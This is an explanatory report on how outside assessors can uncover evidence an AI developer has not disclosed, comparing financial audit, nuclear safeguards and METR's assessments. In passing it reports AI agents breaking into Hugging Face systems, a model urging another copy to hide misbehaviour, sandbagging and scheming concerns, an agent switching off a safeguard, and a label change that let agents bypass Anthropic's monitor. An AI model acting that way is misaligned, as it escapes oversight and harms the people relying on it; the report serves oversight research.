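# How outside assessors can find evidence that an AI developer has not disclosed

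## What outside assessors examine, and what they may not know exists

In a third-party assessment of an AI developer, people from outside the company examine its models, safeguards or practices. The developers here are the companies that train and run the most capable AI models, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Writers call the outsiders evaluators, auditors or assessors, without much consistency. "Assessor" is the safest term because it does not suggest the settled rules of financial audit.

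Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, divide auditing into verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation measures or characterises a system or the organisation that runs it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments more narrowly, as evaluations of frontier models that confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. The difference matters because an assessor who has a model can test it, but a company consists of thousands of people and systems and can leave out a great deal without anyone outside noticing.

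Lawmakers have begun to require outside assessments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent external evaluators, and that an Illinois law requires large developers to commission an independent audit every year. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on what an assessment should cover, and names the depth of access as a central difficulty.

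### What a developer holds

The public sees the finished version of an AI model. The developer also has checkpoints, versions saved at intervals during training, which can reveal things that the finished version does not. Charnock and colleagues give the example of scheming, where a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal. Signs of scheming may be visible halfway through training but absent from the released version. Developers also keep variants without the usual safeguards, and they use some models only for internal work.

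The evidence also includes training data, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, the developer's own test scores at each stage, and figures on computing power and staffing. Small details in this material can matter. For instance, Anthropic disclosed that a configuration error had made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes, which could teach a model to keep its reasoning innocuous. An outsider with only the finished model would have had little chance of discovering the error.

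A third body of records comes from daily use. Developers run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, to write code, run experiments and monitor other models. These agents leave logs of what they did. When something goes wrong, staff may write an incident report or just discuss it in a chat channel. At a higher level, there are safety cases (written arguments that a system is safe enough to use), records of deployment decisions, and board minutes. Charnock and colleagues list nearly all of these as things an assessor might ask to see, and add what employees know but have never written down.

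Developers keep much of this secret for legitimate reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Outside assessment is supposed to get around this by letting a few trusted people read what the public cannot and report their conclusions.

### From testing models to working inside companies

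For several years assessors mostly tested models through an external interface, sending prompts and studying the replies. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that rigorous work should also look inside the model. Developers widened access in some cases. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI stated that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the candidates for release.

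Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that most assessors had no more access than an ordinary user. They also found that assessments were one-off snapshots of systems that developers kept changing, and that few assessors examined how the company managed risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes what a test of the final checkpoint misses. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place it runs.

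Assessors next read developers' own safety arguments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published reviews of Anthropic reports on sabotage risk in October 2025 and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* then assessed companies, independently of any product launch. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI.

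In March 2026 a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access similar to an employee's. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, carried out the second at OpenAI that summer, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face. METR (2026) still followed the older pattern when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It worked through an interface and also had the model's raw reasoning and some questionnaire answers. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

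In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outsiders employee-like access. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, urged every frontier company to do the same, and to give access to serious incidents and operating practices as well as models. METR staff started at Anthropic on those terms in October. In November OpenAI signed up four organisations for narrower pilots. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the pilots but argued that they fall short of the promise.

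The material that outside assessors examine has changed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week METR study at Anthropic that drew on performance data for unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems.

### The discovery problem

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still describe the redacted material to the public in outline, because it had read it. Evidence that a developer hasn't shown the assessor is a harder problem, because the assessor may not know it exists.

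Let R be all the evidence inside the developer, whether in a file or in somebody's memory, that would change the assessor's conclusion or its confidence in that conclusion. R also includes evidence that no longer exists. Let K be the part of R that the assessor knows about, or suspects specifically enough to ask for. The discovery problem concerns the rest of R, which is relevant evidence that the assessor has no particular reason to request. The assessor has to find items in that remainder and judge how large it is. Judging its size is difficult because the assessor can count K but not R, so it cannot calculate what share of the evidence it has reached.

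As a workable test, a request is specific enough if the assessor could recognise a refusal. An assessor who asks for the March results for a particular checkpoint can tell if the developer doesn't provide them. If the assessor asks for "everything relevant", the developer's staff must decide what that covers, and the assessor has nothing to compare their choice with.

METR's work at Anthropic in March provides a real example. According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitoring system covered only traffic labeled as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting removed the label and let the agent's actions bypass the monitor. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outside assessor would be unlikely to think of requesting the code that applied the labels. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization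 of Proof* (2026), a study of seven sources of asymmetry between AI companies and those who seek evidence from them, makes the general point that expertise affects whether a party can frame a targeted request.

A refused request is easier for assessors to handle than evidence they don't know exists. In the Hugging Face investigation, the assessors could not query the model involved. They knew what they lacked, so they could report the limitation and weaken their conclusions to match. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant every request unless they have a specific reason to deny it, and that they share the reason. This is sensible, but it doesn't help when assessors don't think to make a request.

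A false answer is a different problem from an omission, because the assessor has asked the right question and has a statement it can check. An account can leave out something important even when every statement in it is accurate. For example, OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored. The Hugging Face incident still escaped notice, because the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests in question. That gap was serious even if the figure was accurate. An assessor that asks "Is that everything?" and gets a false "yes" faces both problems, because the answer is false and gives no clue where to look.

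Giving assessors more documents does not ensure that they find the evidence. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has assessed around 30 AI companies, argues that a million documents are as useless as none. His remedy is access to people. He overstates the case, since assessors can search a million documents, but they may still have the decisive page in their files without anyone having opened it.

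### Why evidence stays out of sight

Sometimes a person hides the evidence, perhaps because a bad finding can delay a launch, embarrass the company or end up in court. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a developer has softened or withheld negative findings. They propose four levels of assurance for assessments. An assessor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and in January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

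Perhaps more often, someone knows about the evidence but honestly thinks it is irrelevant. People who prepare material for an assessor have to decide what to include, and they base that decision on their own understanding of the question. An engineer who thinks an early checkpoint no longer matters will not mention its test scores. Nobody has settled what should be included, which is one reason METR called for clearer standards on what developers should disclose to assessors.

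Evidence can also be so scattered that no manager knows of it, so managers' sincerity is weak evidence that they have disclosed everything. For example, one team may have a log and another a related complaint, but nobody has connected them. Anthropic has reported cyber incidents during its own testing that it did not detect at first. If an assessor had asked Anthropic's managers about such incidents before the company detected them, even a sincere answer would have left them out.

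Finally, there may be no record, because no one made or kept one. Charnock and colleagues point out that staff may have concerns they have never raised with management. In the Hugging Face investigation, the assessors estimated that around 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because computing sessions had reset or ended early.

These four situations look the same to an outside assessor, who sees no evidence in any of them, but they call for different responses. A better-worded question may bring out information that an honest employee thought irrelevant, but it will not persuade someone who is hiding it. A thorough search can bring scattered records together, but only if those records exist. The reasons evidence is missing also overlap in practice. For example, an engineer who avoids writing things down for fear of lawsuits has deliberately left no record.

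### Four routes and five test cases

Assessors can get evidence in four broad ways, which differ mainly in who chooses what the assessor sees. In curated disclosure, the developer selects the evidence it provides, including its answers to questions. With an enforceable right to demand or inspect evidence, the assessor can obtain material the developer has not offered. In interviews and tips, employees say what they know, whether or not the company would have volunteered it. With a document index, the assessor receives a list of existing records with enough description to choose which to open.

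Five invented cases make the comparison concrete. In each, an assessor is examining how safely a developer uses AI agents internally.

- **(a) The missing model.** The assessor asks for a list of all models in internal use and receives six names. A research group is running a seventh, more capable model to write training code. Whoever compiled the list may have concealed it, thought an experimental model did not count, or never heard of it. The model uses computing power and its users need permissions, so it has left traces in other systems.
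- **(b) The dropped result.** A model scores above the developer's danger threshold on a hacking test. An engineer finds a fault in the test, repairs it and runs it again, and the new score is below the threshold. The assessor receives only the second score. The repair may have been entirely proper, but the assessor cannot judge that without knowing there was a first run.
- **(c) The incident in chat.** An agent uses a password that nobody gave it. Three engineers discuss this in a chat channel, change the password and go back to work. They file no incident report, so the official incident log contains nothing about it, and the manager who supplies that log believes it is complete.
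- **(d) The unwritten concern.** An engineer suspects that the monitoring system misses harmful actions in very long tasks. She has mentioned it to one colleague over lunch. She has run no test and sent no message, and her suspicion may be mistaken. No search of documents, however good, will turn it up.
- **(e) The deleted log.** The developer's systems erase agent logs after 30 days. One of them recorded an agent switching off a safeguard in April, and the assessor arrives in June. Nobody read the log or decided to destroy it in particular. The retention rule still exists, and so may a record that the agent ran that day, but neither describes what the agent did.

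## How to test whether anything important is missing

An account is accurate if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing important. The list of six models in case (a) may be accurate, but it is not complete. Whether an omission is important depends on the conclusion the assessor is trying to reach. A model that nobody has run since 2023 would hardly change a judgment about how safely the company works now, but one that writes training code could.

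Financial auditors treat the accuracy and completeness of a company's accounts separately. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Under *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, managers who present accounts make several distinct assertions, explicitly or implicitly. One is existence, meaning that the assets and debts in the accounts are real. Another is completeness, meaning that the accounts include every transaction and balance that belongs there. ISA 315, an international auditing standard, also lists accuracy and completeness as separate assertions. An auditor needs evidence for each, and may have excellent evidence that the recorded sales took place but very little that the company has recorded all its debts.

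### Where the check starts

Masomo Msingi's study notes for accountancy students illustrate the difference with a stock count. To check that the recorded stock exists, an auditor picks items from the records and looks for them in the warehouse. To check that the records are complete, the auditor picks items in the warehouse and looks for them in the records. The two checks involve nearly the same work, but only the second can find a pallet that nobody recorded.

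Taking a bigger sample from a list does not help an assessor find items missing from it. An older version of the PCAOB's sampling standard illustrates this with receivables, the money that customers owe a company. An auditor can write to every customer on the company's list and ask whether the balance is right. The replies may expose false entries, but the auditor never contacts customers who aren't on the list.

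The standard test for missing debts is the search for unrecorded liabilities. Suppose a company closes its books on 31 December and lists what it owes its suppliers. The auditor obtains the bank's record of payments for January and February and finds a £40,000 payment to a haulage firm. The invoice shows that the firm did the work on 18 December, so the company already owed the money when it closed its books. If the debt isn't in the December list, the auditor has found an omission that nobody pointed out. *Testing of Completeness Assertion for Accounts Payable and Purchases*, a set of revision notes, includes this tracing of later payments among its tests and warns that companies are especially likely to understate what they owe suppliers.

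The search works because the company has to pay its hauliers if it wants deliveries, and because the bank keeps its own record. It will miss a debt that the company leaves unpaid until the auditor has gone, and it may miss one if the company's files are chaotic. ISCA, Singapore's institute of chartered accountants, gives the example of a car accessories trader that may not file its unpaid invoices, which raises the risk that its list of debts is incomplete. A fast-growing AI developer could easily have the same trouble with records of its experiments.

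The source of the record therefore matters as well as the direction of the check. Under the PCAOB standard, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company and when the auditor obtains it directly. Asking the company's staff is not enough on its own. If a company forwards an electronic file from its bank, the auditor must learn how the company received and stored the file, and must either test whether the company changed it or test the controls over such files. For reports that the company produces itself, the auditor must test their accuracy and completeness, or the controls over both.

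### Twelve models and fifteen training runs

An assessor could use the same method to look for the missing model in case (a). Suppose a larger developer lists 12 models. Training a large model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks, and the software that assigns chips to jobs normally keeps a record of each job. The assessor asks for these records and finds 15 large training runs, 12 of which match the listed models. The assessor can then ask about the other three, and would notice if the developer refused to explain them.

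The explanations may be innocent, but each should have left traces. If engineers abandoned a run, its use of chips should stop early and no other system should load the resulting model. If the run was a further stage of training for a listed model, it should start from one of that model's checkpoints. If the run produced a model that staff now use, there should be records of their requests to it and the permissions they needed. Saying that the run was only an experiment is not enough, since an experimental model can write training code as well as any other.

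The assessor has to match each run to a model, because equal totals would prove little. There could be 12 runs and 12 listed models even if two of those models were minor variants that needed no large run and two of the runs produced models missing from the list.

The job record may also be incomplete, so the assessor should compare it with the total computing power available. The difference limits how large any missing job could be, although it does not identify what is missing. Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips and the assessor examines 90 days, which makes 9 million chip-days. If the job record accounts for 8.1 million, 900,000 are left over. A training run that uses 10,000 chips for 30 days takes 300,000 chip-days, so three runs of that size could fit into the gap. Idle chips and repairs probably explain most of it, but until someone demonstrates this, the assessor cannot rule out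 a hidden run. If better records reduced the gap to 90,000 chip-days, the assessor could rule out a run of 300,000 chip-days, but not a much smaller one.

Testing for missing evidence requires comparing the developer's disclosures with a record that it could not easily edit to hide omissions. The most promising records are those made before the assessment for some other reason. A cloud provider's bill is a good example, because the provider keeps a copy and has a financial reason to charge for all the computing used. Electricity use and chip deliveries can help check the total. If the developer owns the data centre and supplies every figure itself, the comparison can still expose carelessness, but a determined developer could alter both sets of records.

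The same approach works for some of the other test cases. For the dropped result in case (b), the assessor can start from the system that runs the tests, which would show two runs of the hacking test although the developer reported only one score. For the incident in chat, the assessor can list passwords that staff changed outside the normal schedule and look for each change in the incident log. The approach cannot recover the deleted log or the engineer's unwritten concern.

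### What nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses technical measures called safeguards to verify that states keep their legal promise not to divert nuclear material into weapons. A state declares its material, and inspectors check the declaration. In Iraq, they checked only declared material until 1991, when the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme, according to a U.S. Department of Energy timeline. Measuring the declared material, however carefully, could not show inspectors what Iraq had left out.

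The IAEA distinguishes between the correctness and the completeness of a state's declaration. According to its training slides, inspectors verify correctness to give assurance that the state has not diverted declared material, and completeness to give credible assurance that it has no undeclared material. In 1995 the agency's governing board reaffirmed that comprehensive safeguards agreements should cover both. Inspectors also needed a technical and legal basis for checking completeness, and according to the IAEA, a programme called 93+2 set out to create one. In May 1997 the board approved a model for an Additional Protocol. States that accept the protocol give the agency more information and access to more locations.

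If a state carries out both its comprehensive agreement and the protocol, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material in the state has remained in peaceful activities. The agency calls this the broader conclusion. According to Hiroshima for Peace, it rests on finding no indication of diversion, which is weaker than proof that there is nothing to find. It also depends on continued access. Iran, for example, began applying the protocol provisionally in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021.

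Many states get only a narrower conclusion. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that 137 states had both agreements in force in 2024. The agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude only that declared material had remained in peaceful activities. The narrower conclusion is not an accusation. The magazine's report on the previous year links it to the agency's evaluations of whether undeclared material and activities were absent.

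AI assessors could adopt this practice without needing similar treaties. "The 12 models are as the developer describes them" and "we looked for other models and found no sign of any" are different conclusions, and an assessor who has evidence only for the narrower one should say so. The comparison with nuclear material has limits, because a model is a file and not a physical substance that inspectors can weigh, like uranium. Brundage and colleagues point out that someone could carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick.

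### How much fraud goes undetected

An assessor who finds three omissions still doesn't know how many remain. Fraud researchers have the same problem. As the economist Luigi Zingales put it in Fortune (2023), "the only thing you observe is the crimes that are caught". In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) got around this problem by studying the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen.

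Andersen audited the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. It also audited about a fifth of large listed companies in the United States. These companies had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to examine them closely. Journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) were suspicious too. The companies had not expected this scrutiny, so they could not have behaved better beforehand because of it. Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 companies that had other auditors. They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003.

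Let f be the share of companies committing fraud, and d the chance that ordinary scrutiny exposes a fraud. Among companies with other auditors, the share caught committing fraud is f × d. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, the share caught there is f. Dividing f × d by f leaves d, so the researchers could estimate how often ordinary scrutiny exposes fraud without first knowing how common fraud was.

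Dyck and colleagues did this for four kinds of misconduct. The estimate of d was 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed, 0.34 for companies that had to restate their accounts, 0.47 for securities fraud lawsuits, and 0.52 for enforcement releases by the US securities regulator. They trust the figures for auditor-exposed fraud and restatements most, because new auditors were best placed to find these. Together, those two figures give an estimate of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which means that about two frauds in three stayed hidden.

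The result depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other companies before the collapse. Dyck and colleagues tested this with eight measures of fraud or its likelihood for 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them. They also compared misconduct that came to light from 2004 to 2006, when the special attention should have faded, and found no significant difference between the groups. The result also assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud, which is very unlikely. If some frauds escaped, the true detection rate is below 0.33, so the researchers present their estimate of hidden fraud as a minimum.

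There could also be an error in the other direction, because new auditors who feared becoming the next Andersen may have insisted on restatements over borderline accounting that they would normally have accepted. That would raise the count at Andersen's former clients and make ordinary scrutiny look worse than it was. Some of the numbers are also small, with only 21 frauds exposed by auditors in the whole sample, and the fraud cases are allegations that companies settled out of court.

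In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later led to a lawsuit. The researchers divide this by a detection rate of 0.33 to get the paper's best-known estimate, that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud each year, with a range of 7% to 14%. Using the rate of 0.47 that they estimated for lawsuits would give about 7%. They prefer the lower rate because lawsuits also cover matters such as price-fixing, which a new auditor would be unlikely to discover.

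Applying the one-third figure to AI developers would be a mistake, because their omissions are different and often accidental. Still, most of the fraud apparently went unnoticed even though the companies were audited every year, under rules that had treated completeness as a separate matter for years. The study's method may be more useful to AI assessors than the figure. An assessor could choose some of a developer's teams at random, review them far more thoroughly than the others, and compare how many unreported incidents were found in each group. The random choice would serve the same purpose as Andersen's collapse did in the fraud study. As in that study, the comparison would not count anything that even the thorough review missed.

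### Checks proposed for AI developers

Brundage and colleagues give the fullest set of proposals for testing whether the evidence from an AI developer is complete. They warn of "portfolio blindness", where an assessor examines the company's best-known or best-behaved system and treats it as representative of the others. For example, a favourable finding about the main public product may not hold for internal tools, which can have wider permissions.

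Brundage and colleagues' main technical remedy is compute accounting. The assessor tracks how the company used its computing power, to verify that it did what it described and to put an upper limit on how much undisclosed training or use could have taken place. A gap in this accounting may mean that the company is misleading the assessor, or that it doesn't fully understand its own activities. Brundage and colleagues would add random samples of logs and of the records that trace how a model was made, structured comparisons between public and private documents, and protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers. They also want research on "proof of training", techniques that would let a developer demonstrate which computation produced a model.

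How much these checks can establish differs greatly across the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose.

| Level | Evidence that bears on completeness | What the assessor could still miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written statements and a limited set of company documents | Undisclosed models and training runs; any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
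| 2 | Computing records, samples of logs, past incidents, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Detailed compute accounting, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Logs that reveal tampering, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

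The judgment on level 2 seems slightly too pessimistic. Brundage and colleagues expect assessors at the lower levels to take claims about computing power largely on trust, and therefore to miss undisclosed training runs. That is right if the developer is hiding a run. But a company that forgot to list a model has no reason to remove it from the job records, so even unverified records could expose the omission. An assessor can therefore compare 12 models with 15 runs before level 3.

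Assessors will not find everything in computing records, even at the higher levels. Brundage and colleagues note that an action as simple as disabling a safety feature can have large consequences, and it uses almost no computing power. They conclude that assessors need both technical checks and people who know what happened and are willing to report it.

Few of these proposals have had a real trial at a leading developer. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues could cite pilots only at the lowest level, such as METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. They also describe how Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested software that lets both sides keep their material confidential during an evaluation. The test used only small systems outside normal production and dealt more with confidentiality than with completeness.

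Developers have since gone further with another of their suggestions, embedding assessors inside the company. METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring system in March exposed a gap in coverage, but METR found it by trying to break the system, not by reconciling records. METR later had figures on Anthropic's computing power for its 11-week study, but it was studying how much AI was speeding up research. In neither exercise did METR try to account for all of a developer's chips and match them to its models.

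Brundage and colleagues recommend that independent teams test an assessor's checks by trying to get round them, for instance by creating "shadow systems" that the assessor is not supposed to know about. A developer could let such a team hide several training runs of known sizes among its ordinary work. The assessor would then learn what share of them the checks caught, and how small a run had to be to go undetected.

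## Disclosure chosen by the developer

In curated disclosure, the developer decides what the assessor receives. It can pick existing documents, answer the assessor's questions, or sign a statement that it has left out nothing relevant. It also decides which models go on the list it supplies, and the assessor needs that list before comparing, for example, 12 models with 15 training runs.

In case (a), the missing model, a developer that sends technical documents about six models has not lied about the seventh. If the assessor asks how many models staff are using and the developer answers "six", the answer is false, though the developer may believe it. A signed statement that the assessor has received everything relevant would be false even if the assessor had never thought to ask about models. Such a statement can therefore cover evidence that the assessor doesn't know exists. It doesn't reveal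 that evidence, but it makes somebody answerable for the claim that nothing relevant is missing.

### METR's assurance checklist

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave the company an "assurance checklist", a set of assumptions to confirm or reject. METR did this because test scores can mislead an assessor if, for example, the model deliberately underperforms. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The public report left out the checklist's exact wording, as METR's Lucas Sato explained, so outsiders could not judge how much weight the answers deserved.

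METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) used a similar checklist in examining Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own against human wishes. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption on the list and briefly explain why. METR published the assumptions but could not publish the answers.

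One assumption was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training, including in earlier checkpoints. METR added the condition that Anthropic had been running monitoring that would be expected to catch such behaviour. This was a good condition to include, because a company's report that it hasn't seen the behaviour means little if it hasn't looked for it. Another assumption, close to a general statement of completeness, was that METR had received everything Anthropic knew about the model that researchers would consider essential for estimating its most dangerous autonomous abilities. Whoever confirmed this had to guess what researchers would consider essential, so an honest "yes" could still leave a lot out.

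Anthropic also chose documents for METR to read, including the unredacted risk report, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not reached one of the company's danger thresholds. It also supplied a draft critique of the risk report by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Evidence that a developer selects can be unflattering, and a critique by insiders can point an assessor to weaknesses it would not have found alone.

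The documents and answers led METR to ask for more detail on five subjects, and one request exposed a mistake. Anthropic had first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to make its reasoning look innocuous. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

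The correction supports using written questions, since a follow-up produced evidence that Anthropic had not offered and perhaps had not known about. But METR pressed the point because it already understood why training pressure mattered. A wrong answer on a subject that METR thought unimportant would probably have gone uncorrected. METR also had to rely on some information that it could not directly verify, such as estimates of the increase in effective computing power from an earlier model to Opus 4.

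METR judged the evidence "reasonably complete", meaning that it saw few places where a little more information could have changed its opinion. This judgment covers only the gaps METR could see. METR also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that a claim to have found no incidents would be more convincing.

One part of the procedure, showing the developer's answers to its own staff, deserves wider use. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the checklist answers, and METR later began interviewing staff to check the answers. If the developer in case (c) had to show its staff the claim that no agent had misused a password, one of the three engineers from the chat channel might object.

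### One questionnaire for four companies

METR's checklist dealt with particular models. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) announced a plan to assess whole companies at regular intervals, partly from information that METR would request from them. The first result was the Frontier Risk Report, which METR produced in four steps:

1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to models and non-public information, some of it in answer to a questionnaire. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.
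2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish.
4. METR wrote the public report, sent the companies a courtesy draft a week before the planned date, and published it in May.

According to METR's *Progress Report March - June* (2026), the companies explained how they used and monitored AI agents and described when they had seen models produce misleading reasoning. Some reported incidents privately. The companies also gave details of their models' architecture, and METR concluded from these that none of the top models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down.

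METR could partly check that conclusion by running four benchmarks with no written reasoning, because a model capable of long hidden reasoning ought to do well on hard problems even when it writes none. METR was much less able to check the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. The word "intentionally" also means that an accident, such as the configuration error that let private reasoning affect rewards at Anthropic, would not contradict such a statement. In its earlier checklist, METR had asked the stricter question of what signals the model had received, whether or not anyone intended them.

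A company could also leave the pilot without any announcement until it approved the first piece of its non-public information for publication. It could therefore read its private report before deciding. A fifth company might have joined, disliked what METR wrote and withdrawn, and the public report would look the same. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. This assurance is useful, but METR could give it only for material it had seen.

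METR says it accepted such terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this influenced both the silent exit and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. Still, an assessor that needs companies to invite it back has a reason to avoid awkward questions.

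This pressure comes mainly from the assessor's need for the developer's cooperation, not from money. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for these exercises, although companies give it free access to models. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that evaluators' funders and staff still have close ties to the AI companies. Even an assessor with no such ties would need that cooperation if it had no power to demand evidence.

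METR used the questionnaire again in June 2026, when OpenAI updated its answers to the key claims for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeating questions saves work, and assessors can see from changed answers where to look. But an old list may have no question about a new practice.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents involving the model, including attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring, because if OpenAI was catching and reporting such behaviour, it would probably catch worse behaviour too. The argument has some force, since a company determined to hide problems would be unlikely to volunteer these incidents. But OpenAI could share only incidents it had noticed, and its monitors missed the Hugging Face break-in. METR warned that a model might be learning to evade the monitoring, and that nobody could rule this out without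 deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. It also advised the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### What auditors ask managers to sign

Financial auditors have long asked for signed statements about completeness, called written representations, and have firm rules about how far to trust them. The international standard for these statements is ISA 580. New Zealand's version, the External Reporting Board's *ISA (NZ) 580 Written Representations* (2011), requires the people responsible for the company's accounts to confirm two things in a letter. They must confirm that they have given the auditor all the relevant information and access agreed in the terms of the audit, and that the accounts include every transaction.

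The auditor needs this letter because, however much other evidence there is, the auditor cannot conclude that managers have supplied everything relevant without asking them and getting their confirmation. But the letter is never sufficient evidence on its own for anything it covers, and even a reliable letter does not reduce the other evidence that the auditor has to collect.

The second rule exists because an auditor cannot tell from a letter denying hidden debts whether the denial is true. Managers who have hidden a debt will sign the letter, as will managers who do not know about the debt and well-informed managers with no hidden debts. ICAEW's *Written representations in an ISA audit*, a guide from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, adds that a statement has value as evidence only if the people making it know about the subject.

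So the letter is useful mainly for its effect on the people who sign it. Managers may think harder about a written statement than about a casual answer, and the auditor can ask them to confirm that they made appropriate enquiries before signing. The letter must also be dated as close as practicable to the auditor's report, and never after it. Under the same rule, an AI developer that completed a checklist in March would have to confirm it again before a report in June, by which time staff might be using a new model.

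A letter can also cause trouble for a company that signs it carelessly. If the letter conflicts with other evidence, the auditor must investigate. If the conflict remains, the auditor has to reconsider the managers' honesty and diligence, and whether everything else they have said is reliable. AI assessors could adopt the same rule. When one checklist answer proves wrong, the assessor should ask how the developer arrived at the others.

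If the responsible people refuse to sign the main confirmations, or the auditor has serious enough doubts about their integrity, the auditor must disclaim an opinion, which means telling readers that it cannot give one. In METR's pilot, by contrast, a company could withdraw without readers learning that it had taken part.

British law backs a similar statement with a criminal penalty. Section 418 of the Companies Act 2006, as enacted, requires the annual directors' report of any company with audited accounts to state that, so far as each director is aware, the auditor lacks no relevant audit information. The report must also state that each director has taken all the steps they ought to have taken to find such information and make sure the auditor knows about it.

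The second part stops directors from relying on ignorance they could easily have cured. They must question their fellow directors and the auditor, and take any other steps that reasonable care, skill and diligence require. If the statement is false, a director who knows this or is reckless about it, and fails to take reasonable steps to stop the report from being approved, commits an offence. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine. A director who asks sensible questions and gets wrong answers in good faith commits no offence, no matter how much the auditor has missed.

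Section 418 covers only information that the auditor needs for its report on the accounts, so a false answer on METR's checklist would fall outside it. A similar law for AI would first have to define what information is relevant. Auditors can use the terms of the audit and decades of practice to decide what belongs in a set of accounts. AI assessors have no established equivalent, so two honest developers could sign the same statement and mean quite different things.

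### The industry's case for confirmation

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose member firms develop advanced AI. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes confirmatory assessment, which checks the developer's own work, from assessment that uses the outsider's own methods. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders may rerun the developer's tests, review its methods, or examine whether its safety conclusions follow from the results. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a danger threshold, but that models near or above one might also need independent testing.

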